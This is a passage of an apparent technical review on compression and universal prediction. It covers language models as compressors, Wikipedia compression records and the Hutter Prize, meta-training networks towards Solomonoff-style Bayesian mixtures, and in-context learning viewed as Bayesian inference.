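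To test whether training a transformer to predict new examples matters, the researchers trained others to reproduce examples already in the input. This second objective doesn't penalise overfitting, and when given 15 noisy points from a simple curve, the networks trained on it fitted needlessly complicated curves. Those trained to predict new examples fitted simpler curves and predicted better when there were few examples, though both kinds did equally well when there were many.

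The in-context learners also did better on small samples than networks trained separately on each task by gradient descent. But on a code-breaking task based on the game Mastermind, the separately trained networks did better once there was plenty of data. A transformer makes only one pass through its examples, while gradient descent can go over them until it stops improving. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer, though it is too old for this result to be much evidence about current models.

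Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training produces learners that follow Occam's razor. I think this is true only relative to the training tasks. In one of their experiments, every task was a sum of three sine waves with the same three frequencies, so a trained network needs to infer only the amplitudes. A curve of this kind is simple for such a network, while a straight line may be hard to learn, even though a program for the line would be shorter. The link to Kolmogorov complexity depends on the weights that hold this knowledge, and the training objective doesn't include the number of bits needed to describe them.

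### Codes that are optimal in the limit

The length of a variational code includes the bits used to describe the weights, but its prior may not capture patterns in them. If a formula generates a million weights, a short program can describe them all, while a code whose prior treats each weight separately uses bits for every one. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, asked whether any code for a transformer's weights can avoid this problem.

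They proved that such codes exist for a family of transformers of increasing size. In their construction, most of the weights form an interpreter that simulates a universal Turing machine. A series of learned vectors placed before the input contains the machine's program, and each bit of the program adds one bit to the code's length. More layers let the program run longer, and more vectors give it more memory. For any dataset, the shortest code for a transformer of a given size is at most a constant longer than the best two-part code whose program stays within that transformer's limits on time and memory. As these limits rise, the bound falls to the length of the best two-part code for any program, plus the constant.

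Gradient descent can't search among such programs directly, so Shaw and colleagues also constructed a variational code that it can minimise. The code's prior for the weights is a mixture of several bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values are cheap. For this code, if we ignore constants and let the limits grow, the shortest lengths are in the order

K(labels | inputs) ≤ Bayesian mixture over programs ≤ variational ≤ two-part

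Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A very short program can solve this task, but transformers usually fail on strings longer than those they trained on. Shaw and colleagues also built a good solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into weights. All the networks in the table fit the training data perfectly.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy beyond training data |
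|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss | Not charged | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The hand-built solution is about 3,000 times shorter than the one that training found, so the objective ranks the right answer first. The difficulty is finding it, as with short programs in general. In a smaller experiment, Shaw and colleagues found that the prior's separate bell curves had merged into one during training, which removed the reward for clustering. They also acknowledge that the constant in their theorem may be large for data of realistic size. If the program were stored in the transformer's main weight matrices instead of the added vectors, the known bound on the number of bits needed to encode it would grow with the square of the program's length.

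### Solving puzzles by compression

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which uses description length to solve, without any earlier training, puzzles from the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

The method trains a new network of 76,000 weights for each puzzle. The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimises a variational code length, which is the information in the numbers fed to the network plus the log loss on the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in any way. Liao and Gu expect a short description of the known grids to produce the right answer as well.

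In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. By the end of training, only four of the 18 groups of input numbers carried information. Those four recorded the positions of the lines between the boxes and which colour belongs to which direction, which is close to what a person would need to state the rule.

With two guesses and about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. A system trained on all the ARC training and test puzzles reached 40.3%. Large pretrained models do much better. Liao and Gu cite a 2024 score of 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. CompressARC's result is still notable because it trained only on the puzzle it was solving.

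The result is weaker evidence for the MDL principle itself, because the loss leaves out the network's weights, even though Liao and Gu describe the goal as finding the shortest complete program. A 30 × 30 grid in ten colours takes about 3,000 bits to write out. Even at one bit each, the weights would take as many bits as 25 such grids. Liao and Gu also gave extra emphasis to the log loss on the known grids, so the quantity they minimised was not exactly a code length. Much of the simplicity must come from the architecture, which treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike and has built-in operations such as shifting by one pixel. They designed it by hand and refined it using the training puzzles.

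## Language models as compressors

A language model can compress any file with arithmetic coding, but the reported compression depends greatly on whether the model's weights are counted. When the weights are left out, the receiver must already have the model, so the result measures only how well the trained model predicts.

### A text model on pictures and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on websites, code and books. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale photographs and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece of a photograph was a patch of 32 × 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel. The weights stayed fixed and the model started each piece with no information from the previous one, so it had to adapt to pixels or sound within a single piece.

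The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original. gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors, PNG is an image format and FLAC is an audio format. All four compressed each file as a whole, and their own size is negligible.

| Compressor | Weights | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | None | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | None | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | None | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
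| FLAC | None | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | Not counted | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | Counted | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | Not counted | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | Counted | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Not counting the size of its weights, Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract reports compressed sizes of 43.4% and 16.4% of the originals, which are better than the figures in its results table, but the ranking is the same either way. Chinchilla ranks last when the weights are counted, because seventy billion weights at two bytes each take 140 GB, 140 times the size of the 1 GB file being compressed. On text, Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, before counting the weights. If that lead held on other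 text, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 GB of it for the extra savings to offset the size of the weights.

The small transformer was trained on the first 100 MB of the same Wikipedia file. It beats LZMA2 on text even with its weights counted, though a tenth of the test data was also its training data. On images and speech it more than doubles the size of the file. It uses about 17 bits for each byte of image, while assigning equal probability to all 256 values would use only eight, so it must often have given high probability to the wrong values. Chinchilla avoids this failure, adding less than 1% even to random bytes, which nothing can compress.

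Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's results on images and speech to in-context learning, and found that the model's compression improves quickly as it processes each piece of data. They think it possible but unlikely that some websites in the training data contained images or sound encoded as text. The text result is harder to interpret, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and the model may have memorised some passages.

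### Small transformers with their weights counted

A model small enough to send along with the file might still compete. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 165 GB of raw bytes, using text, images and audio separately and in every combination. They then froze the weights and compressed a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources the models had not seen (Reddit posts, photographs of celebrities and audiobooks). The models took up between 0.8 and 40.3 MB, so including even the largest increased the compressed size by only about 4% of the original gigabyte.

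The table shows the best results as percentages of the original size, with the pretrained weights counted. The second row gives the result for a program by Fabrice Bellard that starts from random weights and trains on the file as it compresses it. This is a prequential code, so the compressed file doesn't include the network's 187 million weights, which would take 374 MB at two bytes each.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio |
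|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 21.7 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| Bellard's transformer | 20.4 | 28.1 | 50.9 |
| LZMA2 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 69.9 |
| Best specialised format | – | 26.0 (JPEG-XL) | 53.8 (FLAC) |

The small pretrained models beat the general-purpose compressors on all three kinds of data and beat FLAC on audio. According to the abstract, they also beat JPEG-XL, a recent image format, but JPEG-XL did better in the paper's own figures. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues did not intend to build a practical tool. Their model took more than five days to compress the gigabyte of text, compared with 15 minutes for LZMA2, and decompression is even slower because the model has to decode one byte at a time.

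These results held only for kinds of data in the training set. On any other kind, the small transformers did worse than standard compressors. A model trained on all three kinds compressed each nearly as well as a model trained on that kind alone, but training on one kind did not improve compression of another. Training on 33 GB of text alone gave better text compression than training on 82.5 GB of text plus 82.5 GB of images or audio. The small models seem to have learned the statistics of each kind separately, whereas Chinchilla could adapt to a new kind. Chinchilla differed from them in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of the size they tested.

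### Records on a gigabyte of Wikipedia

Compressor developers have competed for two decades on text from a snapshot of Wikipedia taken on 3 March 2006. The current test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of that snapshot. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks more than 200 programs by the size of the compressed file plus the decompressor, with no limit on time or memory. The table lists some entries as of March 2026. The running times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

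| Rank | Program | Method | Total size (MB) | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NNCP | Transformer trained on the file | 107.3 | 67 | 7.6 |
| 2 | cmix | Context mixing | 108.2 | 173 | 31 |
| 3 | fx2-cmix | Context mixing | 110.4 | 76 | 8.8 |
| 4 | jax-compress | Recurrent neural network | 113.4 | 31 | 42 |
| 12 | durilca | Context matching | 127.8 | 0.4 | 13 |
| 80 | xz | LZMA2 | 197.4 | 1.6 | 6 |
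| 96 | CTW | Context tree weighting | 212.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| 161 | gzip | Repeated passages | 322.6 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 |

Bellard's NNCP leads because it trains on the file, which lets it use a large network without adding the weights to the compressed size. Context tree weighting computes an exact Bayesian mixture but needs almost twice as many bytes. The ranking changes a great deal when speed is considered. Durilca finishes in under half an hour, though its total is 19% larger than NNCP's.

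The Hutter Prize pays for progress on the same file under stricter limits. An entry may use at most 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor, and must finish in about 49 hours on a single core of the organisers' test laptop. Its total size includes both the compressor and a self-extracting archive. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, which earns €5,000. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, the record at the end of April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set with fx2-cmix in September 2024. This is slightly more than the figure in Mahoney's ranking because it includes the 441,463 bytes of the compressor, as Bowery (2024) shows in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*.

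Neither program above fx2-cmix in the ranking qualifies for the prize, because cmix needs three times the permitted memory and Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues ran Bellard's transformer on a graphics processor. Context mixing therefore compresses best within the prize's limits, though its current versions also contain small neural networks. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, adds a correction network trained in advance, whose weights take 23,002 bytes. The prize counts those bytes toward the total size, so the network helps only if it shortens the archive by more than that.

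The rules of the Hutter Prize let entrants tune a program to a single file, enwik9, even if it fails on every other input. The changes in *fx2-cmix* include language processing, a transformation for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are heavily overfitted to enwik9, although he sees no sign of this in the older PAQ8. The record is still a valid description length, because the tuned code counts towards the total, but tuning makes it less informative about how well the program would compress other text.

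### Hidden files and a 14-byte description

Hiding some of the test files can discourage tuning. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with eight public files and eight that the organisers kept secret until the final evaluation. The files included protein sequences, source code, Wikipedia text, telescope images and pseudorandom numbers. Entrants submitted 117 working compressors. Each could use up to 8 GB of memory and a decompressor of up to 1 MB, whose size did not count towards the score. A megabyte holds only about half a million 16-bit weights, so the limit excluded pretrained language models of any useful size.

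xEnc3 compressed the sixteen files to the smallest total, 21.20 million bytes. paq8px, a strong PAQ compressor, reduced them to 21.36 million bytes and took more than four hours to compress and decompress them, compared with 15 minutes for xEnc3. The fastest setting of zstd, a widely used general-purpose compressor, ranked first on a score that also rewards speed.

The organisers also tried selected entries on four larger files from outside the contest. The best overall was G9-V1, a context mixer that adjusts small gated networks as it reads. On part of a human genome it used 1.847 bits per symbol, slightly fewer than the 1.874 used by LZMA, the method behind LZMA2. A plain code for the four DNA letters takes two bits per letter, so even G9-V1 saved less than 8%. Ribeiro and colleagues left paq8px out of this test because it was too slow.

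G7-V10 had the fourth-smallest total, largely because of how it compressed one public file of pseudorandom numbers. Ordinary compressors stored this file at essentially its full size. G7-V10 tested whether the numbers came from a standard generator in the C programming library by trying every seed from 0 to 65,535. One seed reproduced the whole file, so the program replaced the file with 14 bytes that record the generator, the seed and the length. A complete description would also include the generator's code, which is in the decompressor, but would still be very short. The method failed on a hidden file made with a different seed. The successful search was feasible only because the seed had 16 bits, rather than 128 like the cipher key.

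*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by asking them to write a short program that outputs given data. The receiver needs only the program and an interpreter for its language, so the size of the model that wrote it does not count toward the compressed size. Anyone can check the program by running it. But the test measures something narrower than prediction, because a model may predict data well without being able to write a short program that produces them.

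### Whether better compression means more capability

The Hutter Prize exists because its founders believe that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, makes the stronger claim in its title that the relationship is linear. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues list it among the studies that compress with large pretrained models and do not count the models' weights in the compressed size. Leaving out the weights is sensible when comparing capabilities, since a user benefits from whatever the weights contain.

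Delétang and colleagues' results fit the claim within one family of models. As Chinchilla grows from 1 billion to 7 billion and then 70 billion weights, its compressed text shrinks from 11.3% to 10.2% and then 8.3% of the original size, and its compressed images and speech also shrink at each step. The claim fits less well across different kinds of system. NNCP, cmix and fx2-cmix all compress enwik9 to about 11% or less, including the size of the decompressor, which is better than the smallest Chinchilla does even when its billion weights aren't counted. Chinchilla was at a disadvantage because it started afresh every 2,048 bytes. Still, nobody would use fx2-cmix to answer questions or write code, and its better compression of this file isn't evidence that it could do either.

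Fraser asks whether the programs that win the prize are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting. The total compressed size cannot distinguish these, because it counts every bit equally. For example, a 3,000-character page that sets out a mathematical problem and ends with a two-digit answer takes about 2,600 bits at NNCP's rate of about 0.86 bits per character. A predictor that solves the problem saves at most 6.6 bits, or about 0.25% of the page's total, compared with one that guesses among the hundred possible answers. A slightly better model of punctuation could save as much. Compression may be a good guide to capability among models with similar designs and training data, but two systems with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

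### Why the figures bound the distance from one side

Ignoring the system software NNCP relies on, the complexity of enwik9 is at most NNCP's total of 107,261,318 bytes. gzip's total is therefore at least 215 million bytes longer than the shortest program that outputs enwik9, and context tree weighting's is at least 105 million bytes longer. For NNCP itself, the minimum gap is zero. No measurement can set a maximum for these gaps, because failing to find a shorter program doesn't rule one out.

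Between 2019 and 2024, the best total for enwik9 under the Hutter Prize's rules fell by only 5%. This slow progress is weak evidence that little room for improvement remains, since ordinary compressors barely shrank the pseudorandom file even though a short program generates it. Entrants may be approaching the shortest program for enwik9, or improving a method that will never find it.

Chinchilla's figure of 83 MB for enwik9 excludes the model's weights. Those weights hold information from other text, so the figure could be smaller than the shortest program for enwik9. A program given Chinchilla's training data could, in principle, repeat the training and then decode enwik9 from the 83 MB. The complexity of enwik9 given that data is therefore at most about 83 MB plus the length of the training program, and it may be far lower.

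## Training networks to imitate the universal mixture

NNCP and Chinchilla learned from text whose sources nobody can list, so nobody can compute the ideal predictor to compare them with. Researchers who generate the training data can choose the sources and how often each occurs. Training a network on sequences from many sources pushes its predictions towards those of the Bayesian mixture over the same sources. If the sources are random programs, that mixture is a computable version of M.

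### Why the mixture minimises the loss

The method, called meta-training, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a source at random, with probability equal to its weight in the mixture.
2. Let the source generate a sequence.
3. Adjust the network to lower its log loss on the sequence, without revealing the source.

The earlier example mixed a source that always prints 1, a source that prints four 1s and then 0s, and a fair coin, with weights in the ratio 4 : 1 : 8. Out of 13,000 training sequences drawn from this mixture, about 4,000 consist only of 1s, 1,000 switch to 0s after four 1s, and 8,000 are coin flips. About 5,500 begin with 1111, made up of all the sequences from the first two sources and one in sixteen of the coin-flip sequences. Of these, about 4,250, or 77%, continue with another 1. The network minimises its log loss after 1111 by giving a 1 a probability equal to that frequency. This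 is the mixture's forecast, although no step of the training applies Bayes' rule.

The general proof is short. Drawing a source and then a sequence from it amounts to drawing the sequence from the mixture ξ. For any predictor ρ,

average log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + KL(ξ ‖ ρ)

where H(ξ), the entropy of the mixture, is the average log loss of ξ itself. Only the KL term depends on ρ, and it is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ. This term is the average gap η in Li and Teng's bounds, so every bit that training takes off the average loss also comes off η. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, credit the argument to a 2019 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues.

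Meta-training suits mixtures that are easy to sample from but hard to compute. Running the reference machine once on coin flips gives a sample from M, but computing M(x) requires summing over infinitely many programs. A trained network produces each forecast in a single pass, without computing this sum. In this form of amortised inference, the heavy computation happens once, during training, and the network then adapts to each new source by in-context learning.

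### What the proof assumes

The proof identifies the best predictor but does not show that training will reach it. The network must be able to represent the mixture, and gradient descent must find the right weights. With generous limits on the programs, the mixture can learn to predict the cipher stream with a 128-bit key. No network of feasible size can do this if the cipher is secure, so none can represent the mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a milder problem. If a program takes s steps to produce its output, a network needs about s layers to follow it step by step, though a shortcut may allow fewer.

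A limited supply of data causes another error. On a fixed set of sequences, the loss is lowest for a network that reproduces the frequencies in that set instead of those in the mixture. In a set of a million sequences of random bits, the first 40 bits are enough to identify almost every sequence, so such a network would memorise the remaining bits and fail on new sequences. Generating new sequences throughout training avoids this. The network is still trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the proof does not show how it will generalise to the others.

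The loss also puts no constraint on predictions for sequences that the mixture never generates. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) studies why this matters for an agent, whose choices determine what its model has to predict. A planner favours actions whose results the model overrates, and those actions may have been rare in training. Suwandi's guarantees assume a small average gap, and he notes that existing theories linking neural networks to Solomonoff induction do not establish such a gap for any deployed predictor.

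### Tests against exact predictors

For small classes of sources, researchers can compute the mixture exactly and compare a network's predictions with it. Genewein and colleagues describe an early test from 2020, in which Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on flips of coins with various biases. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. On new coins, the trained networks' predictions matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor. The networks' internal states also corresponded to that predictor's counts of heads and tails, which makes it less likely that the predictions matched by coincidence, though few inference problems are easier than predicting coin flips. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that chose optimally in simple bandit problems, where an agent picks among levers with unknown payoffs.

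In 2023, Genewein and colleagues tested networks on coins whose bias changes at unknown times, so the exact predictor has to weigh many possible histories of changes. Over 256 flips, the total loss of LSTMs and transformers came within about 0.01 nats of the exact predictor's, and the networks quickly stopped relying on earlier flips after a change. Networks trained with one prior over the times of change did worse on data from a different prior, as does the exact predictor for the first prior. The networks had therefore learned the prior in their training data as well as a general ability to adapt.

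### From context trees to random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the method to a much broader class. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added stack or tape for storage, and transformers, each at three sizes. The largest transformer has six layers. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, for a total of 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols each. Separate training runs used context-tree sources, algorithmic tasks and random programs.

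On trees of depth up to 24, CTW is the exact mixture. The large transformer and the large LSTM matched its average loss over 6,000 test sequences, and the transformer's predictions on an individual sequence were also nearly the same as CTW's. Grau-Moya and colleagues report similar performance at every tree depth. The average alone could hide failures on large trees, because half of the trees drawn from CTW's prior are a single coin and about 70% depend on at most the previous two bits. The networks had the most trouble with contexts of medium length, and contexts of 11 bits or more were too rare for reliable figures.

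The 15 algorithmic tasks include reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. They come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks tasks by the memory they require: a fixed number of states, a stack, a limited tape or an unlimited tape. Each sequence contained several inputs and outputs for one task, and a single network trained on all the tasks. The large transformer clearly did best. However, none of the tasks comes from the top level, where Grau-Moya and colleagues place any reasonable approximation to Solomonoff induction.

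For the random programs, they designed BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language from 1993. Its memory is a tape of 200 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16. It has seven instructions: `>` and `<` move along the tape, `+` and `-` raise and lower the current number by one, `[` and `]` open and close a loop that repeats until the current number is zero, and `.` prints the current number. The sampler draws each instruction when the program first reaches it and skips surplus closing brackets, so every program can run. It stops a program after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols.

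An instruction drawn uniformly from seven takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits to specify. The table gives the resulting lengths of three programs.

| Program | Output | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `+[.]` | 1s forever | 11.2 |
| `+[>.+<]` | 0 to 16, over and over | 19.7 |
| `+..........[.]` | 1s forever | 39.3 |

The counting program takes six steps per symbol, so the limit of 1,000 steps cuts it off after 167 symbols. Most random programs print simpler sequences, and only about one in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern. If the training data had the same proportion, about 12,800 of its 64 million sequences were irregular.

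### What beating a loose bound shows

Computing the exact mixture over these programs takes too much computing power, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on the mixture's loss. For each test sequence, they took the program that had generated it and removed unnecessary brackets, pairs of instructions that cancel out, and any instructions first run after the last print. They used the length of the shortened program, in bits, as the bound, which holds by dominance.

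Every network had a lower average loss than the bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this non-trivial, because the bound uses the generating program and the networks never see it. But the bound can be far above the mixture's loss. Suppose the sampler draws the last program in the table, which prints ten 1s separately before starting its loop. The shortening rules leave it unchanged, so the bound is 39.3 bits. The mixture also contains `+[.]`, which prints the same sequence, so its loss is at most 11.2 bits. A network with a loss of 30 bits would be below the bound, but its loss would be more than two and a half times the mixture's.

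Even the smallest networks beat the bound, including recurrent networks with 16 units in their single recurrent layer, so beating it does not show whether a network imitates the mixture closely or roughly. The larger networks had lower losses, which shows that they learned more of the patterns in program output. Losses were also higher on the outputs of longer programs, as Solomonoff's theory predicts, but the same would probably be true of a predictor that merely recognised repetition. Running CTW on the same sequences would help show whether the networks had learned anything beyond short-range statistics.

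### Transfer and longer sequences

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the program-trained networks on the other two kinds of data. Transformers benefited most on the algorithmic tasks, but the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs benefited most on tree sources, where the researchers used networks trained on a two-symbol version of BrainPhoque.

The baseline in these tests gave every symbol the same probability, which is easy to beat on tree sources. Half the trees are single biased coins, and CTW's prior gives more weight to strong biases. Counting 0s and 1s alone would bring the average loss on these coins down from 1 bit per flip to about 0.56 in the long run. The gain on tree sources may therefore come almost entirely from counting.

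Networks from all three kinds of training performed worse on sequences longer than those they were trained on. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the test sequences to 1,024 symbols, transformers of every size deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their predictions were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best, while CTW works at any length. The large transformer and the large LSTM had both matched CTW at the training length of 256 symbols, but such a match does not show that a network has learned CTW's algorithm.

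Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the transformers' positional encoding, the numbers that mark each symbol's place in the sequence. The numbers for places after 256 never occurred in training. A different encoding might prevent this failure, but outside the training distribution, any network's predictions depend on its architecture, and the Bayesian argument guarantees nothing about them.

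### Changing which programs are likely

Few random programs do anything interesting, so it would help to sample the interesting ones more often. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this can be done without losing universality, a result close to Sterkenburg's theorem about biased input bits. Let Q be a computable probability distribution over the infinite instruction streams fed to a universal machine U. If Q gives every finite beginning a positive probability and every individual infinite stream a probability of zero, the outputs follow Solomonoff's prior for another universal machine V.

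The proof builds V from arithmetic coding, which can turn fair coin flips into a stream with the probabilities in Q and back again. V decodes its input this way and runs the result on U, so fair flips produce each output with the required probability. V must also run every ordinary program, so the proof uses a header that makes U reverse the decoding and run the original bits. Putting the code for that header in front of any ordinary program lets V run it.

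Q must also not lose probability. The weight 4^(−length) does, because each extra bit of program divides the weight by four instead of two, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior. On fair coin flips, the resulting prior gives the next bit a probability below 1/3 infinitely often.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used the theorem to justify a sampler that chooses each instruction according to the previous two. After they fitted it to programs with interesting output, it avoided pairs of instructions that cancel out and chose the print instruction about twice as often. The share of interesting sequences rose from 0.02% to 2.5%. They trained the networks in their reported experiments with the original sampler, so those results do not show whether data from the new one improve prediction.

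Genewein and colleagues take the theorem to mean that trainers can favour programs resembling human data and still converge on universal prediction. This is true of the full mixture, but changing Q has the same effect as changing the reference machine, so it makes some sources easier to learn and others harder. A mixture limited to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells is not universal under any Q. At that scale, the choice of programs determines which sources a network can learn well, and the theorem does not help to make that choice.

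### Random networks instead of random programs

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the random programs with random neural networks. Its generator creates an LSTM with random weights, feeds it noise and stores the character sequences it produces. Later LSTMs receive some of these sequences as input, so a sequence may pass through many random networks before a transformer trains on it. Although computation cannot add information to noise, it can add structure that a predictor can learn to exploit, such as recurring characters.

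Bloem proves that each extra pass preserves what the previous passes could generate, up to a constant factor, as long as one of the possible networks copies its input. Under further conditions, n + 2 passes dominate a universal machine that runs for n steps.

The constant in this second result is a serious weakness, because one pass simulates one step of the machine only if the random LSTM has suitable weights. If the chance of that were 2^(−100), every step would add 100 bits to the regret bound. For a program that runs for 1,000 steps, the bound would be more than 100,000 bits, while writing out one of Bloem's 512-character training sequences takes only 4,096 bits. Bloem acknowledges that the constant shrinks exponentially and that the proof does not extend to the unlimited universal distribution.

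The experiments give the method stronger support. Without training on any real data, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than uniform guessing, which takes 8 bits per character, and larger versions did better. On some datasets it also beat a much stronger baseline, a Markov model that learned from the same context using up to five preceding characters. The Markov model still won on some synthetic data for which a better predictor exists by design, although a universal predictor should eventually beat it on all these sources. Bloem also reports that networks trained on real data converged faster and generalised better after this pretraining, so random computation seems to be a useful starting point for learning.

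### Problems that remain open

Genewein and colleagues think there is still a large gap between trained networks and the ideal, and they list practical bounds on it as an open problem. They split a network's loss on a source μ into the entropy of μ, the KL divergence from μ to M, and the KL divergence from M to the network. As written, this split is exact only when averaged over sources, weighted by the prior. For a single source, the last term must be averaged over data from that source, and Li and Teng's bounds allow it to be very large when the source is rare.

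It is also unclear how much of a large computation a network can amortise. In a chess experiment that the review describes, Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a strong chess program, on 530 million positions. Without search, a transformer with 270 million weights solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. In a tournament, the transformer was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. A transformer half the size had reached 2,259, so doubling the number of weights added only 40 points. More data or a still larger network might help, but Genewein and colleagues cannot rule out a limit in the architecture.

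Another problem is how to steer a trained predictor towards a particular task. A prefix of 70 heads and 30 tails prepares a network trained on coin flips for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the next coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 70% of the time or one that does so 30% of the time, no prefix prepares the network for both, because more evidence makes it settle on one bias. Nobody has established whether a short prefix can always steer Solomonoff's predictor to a chosen task.

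Using a predictor to choose actions creates a different difficulty. Suppose a network learns the tiger problem from records of an expert who knows which door hides the tiger and always opens the other, which hides the gold. If the network then acts by sampling from its own predictions, it picks a door at random and treats that choice as evidence that the gold is behind it. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions. Ortega has proposed a form of Solomonoff induction that learns from the world's responses but not from its own actions, though no one had tested it in practice when the review appeared.

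The review also discusses why large networks do well on apparently new tasks. Their training data may have been broad enough to include similar tasks, or their architecture may generalise well beyond the data. These explanations are much harder to separate when the training data is text from the internet, because researchers don't know the limits of the training distribution. With synthetic data, they can at least tell which test sources were in the training mixture.

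## Whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference

One explanation of in-context learning is that language models, like networks trained on synthetic mixtures, treat the prompt as evidence about which source produced it. More precisely, the hypothesis is that there is a prior over sources for which the Bayesian mixture's forecast equals the network's after every context. Statisticians call the mixture's updated weights the posterior and its forecast the posterior predictive.

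The hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian inference is trivial unless it specifies the possible sources, such as those behind the training data or all coins with a fixed bias. Otherwise, any network that assigns probabilities to sequences is itself a possible source, and a prior that gives this source all the weight reproduces the network exactly. Even with the sources specified, the hypothesis is much weaker than the claim that the network approximates Solomonoff induction. For example, the KT estimator is exactly Bayesian, but its prior covers only coins with a fixed bias, so it never learns the pattern 010101….

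### Prompts as evidence about a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats each training document as the product of a hidden concept. In short biographies, for instance, the concept is that a name is followed by a nationality and then an occupation. A model has to infer the concept from the start of a document to predict the rest. A prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" gives evidence for the biography concept, so the model continues Marie Curie's name with "Polish".

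In their theory, each concept is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a source that moves at random between hidden states and outputs symbols that depend on the state. Prompts differ from training documents, since a real biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps might be more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one. The main theorem therefore requires the evidence within each example to outweigh the distortion caused by the jumps between examples.

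Suppose each token gives an average of 0.5 bits of evidence for the right concept over a rival, and each join between examples can remove up to 3 bits. A five-token example gives 2.5 bits on average, which is less than a join can remove, so the theorem does not apply. With ten tokens, each example gives 5 bits on average, for a net gain of at least 2 bits, and ten such examples typically shift the odds toward the right concept by a factor of about a million.

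The theorem also assumes that the right concept was in the training mixture, that this concept gives the prompt a positive probability, and that the separator between examples is not much more typical of one concept than another. Under its assumptions, the mixture's most likely answer becomes the best one as the number of examples grows. The theorem does not cover the probabilities the mixture gives to the other answers. Xie and colleagues also prove that when some other concepts are too similar to the right one to rule out, the extra error still shrinks as the examples get longer.

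The theory concerns the exact mixture and assumes that the language model matches it. "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" also tests whether real networks behave similarly, by training small ones on 1,000 synthetic documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts outside the mixture.

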